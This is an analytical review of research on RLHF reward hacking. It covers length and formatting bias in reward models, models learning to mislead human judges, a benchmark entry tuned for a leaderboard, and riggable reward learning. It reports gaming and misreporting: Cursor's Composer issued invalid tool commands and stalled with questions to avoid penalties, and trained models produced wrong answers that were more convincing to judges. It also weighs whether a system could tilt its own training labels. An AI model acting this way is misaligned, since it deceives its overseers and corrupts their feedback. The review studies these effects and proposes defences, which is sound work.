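The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. When the researchers kept the trained model closer to the original, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near the length limit and could not grow much. In all three cases, the method also attributes to length any improvement that came from useful content in the longer answers.

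WebGPT's labels favoured longer answers the least, with a log-odds of 0.23, yet length explained almost all of its reward gain. The reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. Its predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most pairs and became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer had won. Its confident errors usually favoured the longer answer. Human choices that depend on many subtle qualities and slightly on length can therefore produce a reward model that measures mainly length.

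Training can then magnify even a small weight on length. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty, λ·D, where D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the original model's and λ sets the price of drifting. In theory, the best trade-off is to produce each answer y with probability

p_trained(y) ∝ p_original(y) · e^(R(y)/λ)

If the original lengths follow a bell curve and each standard deviation of length adds γ to the reward R, this formula moves the average length by γ/λ standard deviations. Singhal and colleagues used λ = 0.04. At that value, a γ of only 0.1 would make the average answer 2.5 standard deviations longer, even though this longer answer would beat the original model's average answer only 56% of the time (σ(0.1 × 2.5) ≈ 0.56). A slight preference in individual choices could therefore change a model's writing a great deal.

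In practice, training usually stops short of this optimum, and rewards eventually stop rising with length. In the experiments, tripling λ cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120 but barely changed the length of the Stack and RLCD answers.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Language models, standing in for human judges, then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Models trained on the length formula won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while those trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may favour long answers, so these figures don't show what people would have preferred.

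Length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model lengthened its answers with more description instead. Rewarding length alone may therefore have changed the content too.

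### When wrong answers become more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model better at the task or only better at seeming right. They used two tasks with known correct results.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried one reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the model wrote a program in Python. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in a similar way, with two or three simple tests of their own.

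The researchers then hired people to judge the models' work from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For reading, 35 native English speakers with experience in reading and question answering had three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per question and could run the program on their own tests. Judges earned more when they were right, never saw the same question twice, and did not know which model produced the work.

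Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their work more often and made more mistakes in judging it:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong work accepted as correct | Log-odds shift in accepting wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 1.0 |
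| Reading, reward model from arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 1.0 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.8 |

In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than guessing. Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors on the trained model's work, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. The judges didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

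The figures for judges accepting wrong work come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which questions the model could answer. But the judges assessed one piece of work at a time, so a shift of 1.0 in accepting a wrong answer doesn't mean that the answer would gain 1.0 against a correct one shown beside it.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for correctness, it was correct more often, and its incorrect work was much less misleading than under the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the effect.

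### What persuaded the judges

In the reading task, much of the persuasion came from content. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with plausible quotations and statistics. One judge accepted an answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. Presenting the evidence as quotations may have added to its authority, but the claims would still be false without the quotation marks.

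The trained programs were also harder to read. They split the work into fewer functions and had more complicated branching, so judges often gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure let the judge find the error.

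The trained programs probably became harder to read as a side effect of something else, not because the model learned to hide its mistakes through presentation. The reward depended only on whether a program passed two tests, so a confusing layout earned nothing, though it did make the judges' work harder. Passing simple tests did earn a reward directly, and the trained programs often passed the tests that judges wrote for themselves.

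### The disputed setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut each story to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained, so the model answering questions about the stories had little chance of learning to be right. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

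In their rerun, about 98% of the trained model's answers were whichever letter, A or B, it had settled on during training. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have encouraged denser code. That would explain the poor readability even if confusing people had no benefit.

A repeat of the reading experiment with the reward model trained on arena votes gave both models the full story, used the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When most of the story was removed again but the newer model was kept, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the failure to improve, while the slight decline in the original may have depended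 on the older model or other details.

Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique. They say that common training software truncates long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is a realistic concern, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

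The replication doesn't settle whether training makes errors more convincing, because no one judged the new model's answers. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those wrong answers could have become more persuasive too. Even then, people might have accepted fewer errors overall. If they had accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, as in the original experiment, about 20% of all answers would have been both wrong and accepted, compared with about 22% before training and 35% after it in the original experiment.

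The two studies suggest that a model learns to persuade when that is the easier way to earn a reward. It may learn to give correct answers instead if they earn more reward. The risk that it learns to persuade is then greatest on tasks where the model can't find the correct answer and the judge can't check it.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, as Arena was then called. Meta advertised the score of 1417 in its launch announcement and attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it released for download. *Llama 4*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reported that many people had noticed how differently the model behaved on LMArena than elsewhere.

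In more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena promised to update its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions and had optimized this one for chat. The article also notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

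The evidence doesn't support attributing the whole drop from 2nd to 32nd to presentation. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only to 5th. Arena later found that it also lost rank in an analysis that adjusted for tone and emoji as well. The two versions may also have differed in content, and Meta hasn't published enough about how it made the experimental one to separate these causes. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because the differences in score between models were often marginal, according to The Decoder.

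Developers can also tailor a model to voters without training it on any votes, by testing several variants and choosing the one with the highest rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the arena before the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. If the variants differed in style, choosing the highest-rated one would also tend to select the style that voters liked. LMArena disputed some of the paper's claims and defended its own integrity in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

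### Whether newer models still drift

Developers rarely publish the answers a current model gave before its preference training, so outsiders can't easily repeat Singhal and colleagues' measurement. The available evidence is indirect. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues remark that recent models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Excess length was also among the most common failings in the Chinese assistant conversations that *UXBench Pro* examined in 2026.

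Models don't all shift toward the same style. On compar:IA, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b formats its responses heavily while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 is concise, so developers evidently have some control over style.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several features that can raise a reward model's score for a response regardless of its helpfulness, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the question. The paper's method corrects for these features when the trained reward model scores a response, so the model doesn't need to be retrained.

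### Corrections during training

Most corrections change the labels or the reward model. The simplest discards pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. Singhal and colleagues compared this with adding mismatched pairs, in which an answer to the question asked is labeled better than an answer to a different question. These pairs train the reward model to favor relevant answers.

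| Reward model | Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Standard | Accuracy in predicting labels | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Balanced data | Correlation of score with length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Balanced data | Accuracy in predicting labels | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Mismatched pairs added | Correlation of score with length | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
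| Mismatched pairs added | Accuracy in predicting labels | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left a reward model barely more accurate than chance, which suggests it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation remained even though the data no longer favoured long answers. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than it had before training (148 tokens instead of 203) and beat the model trained the standard way in 57% of simulated comparisons.

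Mismatched pairs did not reduce accuracy, but they weakened the link with length without eliminating it. Subtracting a length penalty directly was less reliable, because training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes several other methods. ODIN trains a reward model with separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score before training the language model. Another approach combines several reward models, but they often share the same errors, so this reduces the problem without eliminating it. According to the paper, such methods usually have no mathematical guarantee that they remove the bias.

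*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for each standard deviation of length and 0.1 for each standard deviation of bold text, and the two vary independently. A developer trains the language model until it has drifted by a fixed amount, equal to two standard deviations in a single feature. The model earns the most reward by increasing length by 1.8 standard deviations and bold text by 0.9. If the developer removes the reward for length but allows the same total drift, the model will increase bold text by 2.0 standard deviations.

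Some of the drift that no longer goes into length could go into better content, provided the reward model scores better content higher. A reward model retrained without access to length might give more weight to formatting, as LMSYS's formula for arena votes did without its length term. Developers who correct for length therefore need to check whether other surface features increase after training, and whether people still prefer the new answers when those features are equal.

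## How far a system that controls presentation could tilt its training data

A system that controls only the wording and layout of its answers can probably win several more close comparisons in every hundred. Controlling where the answers appear might add about three more with NVIDIA's annotators, but in Copilot Arena it could win four out of five comparisons between equally good answers. Reward models learn such tilts easily, and further training can enlarge them. However, in the best-documented arenas and annotation projects, people or fixed code control the placement, the question and the pairing, not the models being compared.

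### The effects on one scale

Arenas usually report ratings in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues use the standard conversion, in which one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or 173.7 points.

| Change in presentation | Setting | Log-odds shift | Chance of winning a tied pair | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more bold text | compar:IA votes | 0.10 | 53% | 18 |
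| Second place instead of first | NVIDIA's paid annotators | 0.13 | 53% | 23 |
| One standard deviation more citations | Search Arena votes | 0.21 | 55% | 36 |
| One standard deviation more length | Chatbot Arena votes | 0.25 | 56% | 43 |
| Reworded question | Driving game | 0.44 | 61% | 76 |
| Explanation with a verdict | Fact-checking experiment | 1.02 | 73% | 176 |
| Score on display | Driving game | 1.17 | 76% | 203 |
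| Answer rewritten with more lists | Paired edits | 1.4 | 80% | 243 |
| Top slot, with the Tab key | Copilot Arena, early votes | 1.52 | 82% | 263 |

Some rows are stronger evidence than others. NVIDIA's 0.13 would be a position effect only if the answers in both positions were equally good. Wang and colleagues found a similar lean in the later HelpSteer3-Preference data, and they too say uneven sampling of models could explain it. The figures for bold, citations and length are associations in votes. The game, the fact-checking task and the paired edits were experiments, but of these only the paired edits involved a choice between two chatbot answers.

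Adding up the rows would overstate the effect of using every method at once. Features that usually occur together partly explain the same votes, so adding their separate estimates counts some votes several times. On compar:IA, increasing each of five formatting features (bold, headers, lists, emoji and code blocks) by one standard deviation has a total effect of 0.73 if each feature is estimated in a formula with no other style feature. The total falls to 0.37 when one formula estimates all five, and to 0.24 when that formula also includes length and language. In Elo points, these totals are 126, 64 and 42.

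Effects estimated in a single formula are safer to add together. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether formatting features worked differently in combination, such as whether bold mattered more in an answer with headings, and found no clear extra effect for any of the ten combinations. Adding the effects of length and vocabulary variety to the 0.24 gives 0.48, enough for an answer to win 62% of pairs that would otherwise be tied. This is a generous estimate for wording and layout on compar:IA because it assumes that the features cause the votes and that a model can increase all of them at once without making the answer worse.

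Effects from different interfaces are even harder to combine. For example, a programmer who accepts the top suggestion without reading the other can't be influenced by the other's formatting.

Most of the gain would come from close comparisons. If an answer would otherwise win with probability p, a small shift δ in its log-odds raises that probability by about p(1 − p)·δ, which is largest at p = 50%. A shift of 0.25 raises a 50% chance by about six percentage points but a 95% chance by only about one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports the same pattern for GPT-4 as a judge, with position bias more noticeable when the two models were close in performance and almost absent when they were far apart.

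### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu measured how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate, using 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and two small models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

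The reward signal (the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers) halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy in predicting the original labels fell by just 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption and 4.5 points at 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the corruption.

The two measures diverge because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Reversing a share ε of the labels at random works like inattention in Cai and Li's formula, with η = 1 − 2ε. If ε is below 50%, the reversals narrow the better answer's lead but don't put the other answer ahead. For close pairs, the gap the reward model should learn is multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, so reversing 25% of the labels would halve it. Wu's two models fall on either side of that prediction.

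A smaller gap does little harm if every score shrinks alike, because the ranking stays the same and the developer can compensate by lowering the penalty for drifting from the original model. But at 30% corruption, DeBERTa ranked the two answers differently from its uncorrupted counterpart in 20% of test pairs. Its scores also correlated more strongly with length, at 0.29 instead of 0.16. Random errors therefore seem to have made the model rely more on length, a surface feature, even though the errors favoured neither long nor short answers.

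Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with an uncorrupted model. At 50% corruption, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with more answers to pick from, so to anyone watching those scores, the picks would have seemed to be improving.

Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the score gap in both models, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. The training formula gives some reason to expect the opposite, since a confidently wrong prediction produces a larger correction than an uncertain one. The contrast was also smaller when measured by changed rankings. DeBERTa changed its ranking in 40% of test pairs after the close reversals and 23% after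 the clear ones.

This finding seems to overstate the danger of presentation, which also affects mostly close pairs but changes fewer of their labels. Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, whereas a shift of 0.13 changes about 3% of the labels on tied pairs, and a shift of 1.5 changes about a third. The labels on tied pairs were already coin tosses, so changing one doesn't make it wrong in the way that reversing a clear preference does.

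Wu's results also come from a single dataset, in which Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. Reward models in commercial use are usually much larger, and Gemma's higher threshold suggests that size may help.

### Why a consistent tilt is different

Unlike random errors, a consistent tilt can make labellers favour a response that would otherwise have narrowly lost. Collecting more labels makes this worse in one sense, because the reward model can then estimate the tilt more precisely.

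Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how few tilted labels it takes to give a reward model a preference for formatting. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted any that contained the format they were testing. They then took answers that used bold or lists, made a copy of each without the formatting, and added these pairs to the training data with the formatted version always labelled as better. Finally, they had the reward model compare 200 new pairs of the same sort.

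| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

At 0.70% (at most about 500 pairs), the preference for bold had risen by 1.7 on the log-odds scale and the preference for lists by 1.2.

The experiment made it unusually easy to tilt the reward model. Zhang and colleagues had removed every other example of the format, so the model could learn the format's value only from the added pairs. Ordinary data would contain thousands of other pairs with bold text, and plain answers would win many of them. In the experiment, the formatted version also won every added pair. If people merely leaned towards bold by 0.25, it would win 56% of such pairs, and a reward model that learned this correctly would prefer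 bold 56% of the time, not 88%. The result does show that a reward model can learn about a feature from very little data when no other data contradicts it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with the tilted reward models. Some were trained once on a fixed batch of scored answers, and others were trained online, writing new answers after each round for the reward model to score. The online models used far more bold and lists. After one round on 20,000 prompts, they used about as much formatting as the fixed-batch models did with 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. Formatting is easier to change than the quality of an answer, so changing it raises the reward faster. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a new one on human labels of the more heavily formatted answers.

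### Riggable and influenceable learning

In each of these experiments, a researcher chose the tilt. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask what happens when the learning system can choose it. They consider an agent that learns what its goal is while also trying to score well on that goal.

In their example, a child is choosing between two careers and will adopt whichever one a parent recommends. The example assumes that it is easier to succeed as a banker than as a doctor, with a reward of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. The child can ask one parent.

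If both parents always agree, it doesn't matter whom the child asks. The child learns a fact about the world that it can't change, and Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable, because the child's behaviour changes the goal it should expect to learn.

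More formally, let h be a full record of what the agent did and observed, π its way of behaving, and e(h) the average reward function it would hold after h. A process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π)·e(h)

is the same for every π, from any point in the process onwards. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable one can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent independently has a 50% chance of saying "banker". The child's expected goal is then the same whichever parent it asks, but on days when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.

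Another example shows why that loophole can matter. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and normally its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

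A riggable process can make an agent do things that are bad by every goal it might have. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career, the child with the disagreeing parents still asks her, since the banker's 10 − 1 is more than the doctor's 1. An agent may also avoid learning which goal is correct. In a simulated version, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent asked neither and stayed undecided between the two goals. It pursued the banker's money and credited itself with 4.9 points, but it scored −0.1 by the correct goal, when it could have scored 0.9.

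The same definitions apply to preference labels. Suppose annotators have no real preference between long and short answers, but the interface has a position effect as large as Copilot Arena's. If the system puts long answers in the top slot, 82% of the labels will favour them, and if it puts them below, 18% will. The process is riggable because the expected labels depend on the system's choice. If the company instead randomises the order of each pair, long answers will win half the time on average, and the system can no longer rig the process through placement.

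### Who controls the display

The argument that a model could tilt its own training data through presentation needs four premises:

1. The way answers are displayed changes which one people choose.
2. The system in training controls that display.
3. It can predict which display will help.
4. Training rewards it for using this control.

There is good evidence that presentation shifts preference labels, although the size of the effect varies more than tenfold between interfaces. A language model controls wording and layout, since it writes its own headings, sets its own tone and decides how much to say. It is much less clear that it controls where responses are placed, what question raters are asked or which responses are paired.

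The Copilot Arena extension selects the models and sets their order. Chi and colleagues explain that it favours pairs that respond quickly, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. A fast model could therefore appear more often, but this wouldn't raise its chance of winning once it appeared. On compar:IA, 72% of the decisive votes came from random pairings and 19% from pairings that users selected. Nearly all the rest came from a mode that matches large models with small ones. In the driving game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the displays and questions themselves.

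The nearest deployed examples come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the editor displays a suggestion only if the model is confident enough, and that the company trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. The model therefore affects whether users see a suggestion to judge.

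Cursor reports that a retrained version of its suggestion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers gave it the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model could have achieved the higher rate just by withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Cursor wanted this, because bad suggestions are distracting. But it means an approval rate can rise by more than a quarter without the model producing more work that people approve of.

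*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, it would have edited code much less often.

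Like Armstrong and colleagues' agent that asks neither parent, Composer did better by avoiding feedback. Its behaviour is evidence that a deployed model can learn to affect which of its actions count in training. But users weren't choosing between two answers, and Composer couldn't control placement or the wording of a question.

A model that generates whole interfaces does not necessarily control how people compare them. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated complete app screens, and 20 people compared 600 pairs of them. For each new user, a separate program picked the eight comparisons that would best reveal the user's taste, so the learning system controlled the pairing. But the researchers set the four-point scale, which had no option for a tie, and the models generated only the screens, not the page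 on which people compared them. Twelve people took part in the final test.

None of these examples involves a model that arranges the comparisons used to train it. But companies publish little about the voting screens in their chat products, so such a system could exist without outsiders knowing. It could also arise unintentionally, for example if a company asked an agent to redesign a feedback page to collect more votes and later trained the agent on those votes.

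Even partial control of placement could matter where the position effect is large. Suppose a system put one kind of answer in the better slot in a share q of comparisons, and placement was random in the rest. That kind of answer would win tied pairs with probability 0.5 + q·(σ(δ) − 0.5). With Copilot Arena's effect, controlling one comparison in ten would let it win 53% of tied pairs, the same share as controlling every comparison among NVIDIA's annotators.

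### Predicting the effect and being rewarded for it

A system can learn by trial and error which version wins more often, and so gain from a tilt, even if style features predict individual votes poorly, as they do on compar:IA. With equally good answers, a shift of 1.5 would differ from chance by two standard errors after about 10 comparisons. A shift of 0.25 would take about 260 comparisons, and one of 0.13 about 950. A popular chat product can collect that many votes very quickly.

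Software can also predict how people will respond before it displays anything. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2024) uses records of programmers working with GitHub Copilot to decide which suggestions are worth displaying. Peng and colleagues' method estimates a person's taste from eight choices, and in a small test, people preferred the screens it selected to those from the alternatives. A system could use similar predictions to exploit each user's habit of favoring a particular position.

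Whether training rewards a system for using its control over presentation depends on how the training works. A reward model scores the text of an answer, so it can directly reward extra length or bold text. This caused the length increases that Singhal and colleagues measured. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on imperfect rewards could also produce work that was harder for people to judge.

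In ordinary RLHF, a system that chose a good slot for an answer would get no reward for it in that round of training, because the reward model isn't given the answer's position. The choice would still affect the labels, and the next reward model, trained on those labels, might favour the style of the answers shown in the better slot. The system would benefit only later, and standard training gives it no credit for arranging this. To pursue that benefit, it would have to plan for its own future training, like the agents that Armstrong and colleagues analyse.

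The delay disappears when a company trains directly on what users do. Training then reinforces any action that makes users more likely to accept the result, whether it improves the code or only how the code appears. Broken commands on hard tasks led to better scores for Composer than honest failures did, so it could learn to avoid negative rewards without planning to.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also provide some protection, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate tricks for long, and each trick discovered helps the company improve its training. This is a good argument about broken commands, which annoy people, but it is less reassuring about persuasion. A user won over by a confident tone or a favourable placement accepts the answer and sees no reason to complain.

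### What safeguards remove and what they leave

Randomising the position of answers is the easiest and most effective way to stop a system from tilting labels through position. It works only if code outside the system's control makes the random choice after both answers exist. Even with random order, a large position effect makes real differences in quality harder to detect, as in Copilot Arena. Random order also doesn't prevent tilting through length, tone or an attached argument, because these stay with the answer wherever it appears.

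If the display varied, logging it lets someone check the records to see whether placement was random, for instance by testing whether longer answers appeared more often in one slot. Copilot Arena records which model was on top, how long each suggestion was, how quickly each arrived and who voted. A fuller log would include the exact wording of the question and anything displayed beside an answer. It should also cover cases in which nobody judged anything. Composer was not penalized for broken commands because Cursor had discarded those cases, and the company noticed the clarifying questions because it was tracking how often the agent made edits.

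A developer could also run swap tests and keep only the pairs in which an annotator picks the same answer both times. With a quality gap d and a position effect δ, the odds that the surviving label favours answer A are

[σ(d + δ)·σ(d − δ)] / [σ(−d − δ)·σ(−d + δ)] = e^(2d)

If the two choices are independent, the swap test cancels the position effect completely but doubles the log-odds of every other effect. For example, if annotators favour the longer of two equally good answers by 0.25 in log-odds, the longer answer wins 56% of ordinary labels and 62% of the labels that survive the test. The effect of real quality differences doubles too, so the test neither increases nor reduces the influence of length relative to quality. Repeating each pair also doubles the cost of labelling.

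Discarding close pairs has a similar drawback. It can amplify a lean that annotators share, even if it removes the labels most open to presentation. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA dropped the 22% of tasks whose average preference rounded to zero, because such weak preferences might add noise. Suppose three annotators independently judge a tied pair and each finds one answer slightly better. A two-to-one split averages a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so only unanimous pairs survive. If each annotator's odds of preferring the answer shown second are e^δ, the odds that a surviving label favours it are e^(3δ). With δ = 0.13, 60% of the surviving labels would favour the second answer, compared with 53% of individual judgements. NVIDIA's filters also raised a standard measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, but higher agreement does not protect against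 a shared lean.

Developers can instead try to remove the effect of formatting from the reward model. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold or lists, they lost 57% of their data and the reward model became less accurate. Applying ODIN's method of separate scores to formatting instead of length worked better. It reduced the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred bold from 89% to 50.5%, and the share in which it preferred lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. The method corrects only for features that the developer has thought to measure.

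Armstrong and colleagues propose a more general remedy. In their example, an agent told to follow the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if it were told instead to follow the goal that person would have written had the agent never been switched on. A company could approximate this by setting aside some comparisons with a fixed question, answers in random order and no added notes, and training its reward model only on those. The system could then redesign every other screen without affecting the labels used for training. It would still write the answers that people compare, so it could still influence those labels through its wording.

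The strict version of this remedy would also rule out useful corrections. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's behaviour can influence the modifications. Avoiding that would mean settling the rules in advance, but Cursor stopped Composer's broken commands and needless questions by changing the rules after those problems appeared.
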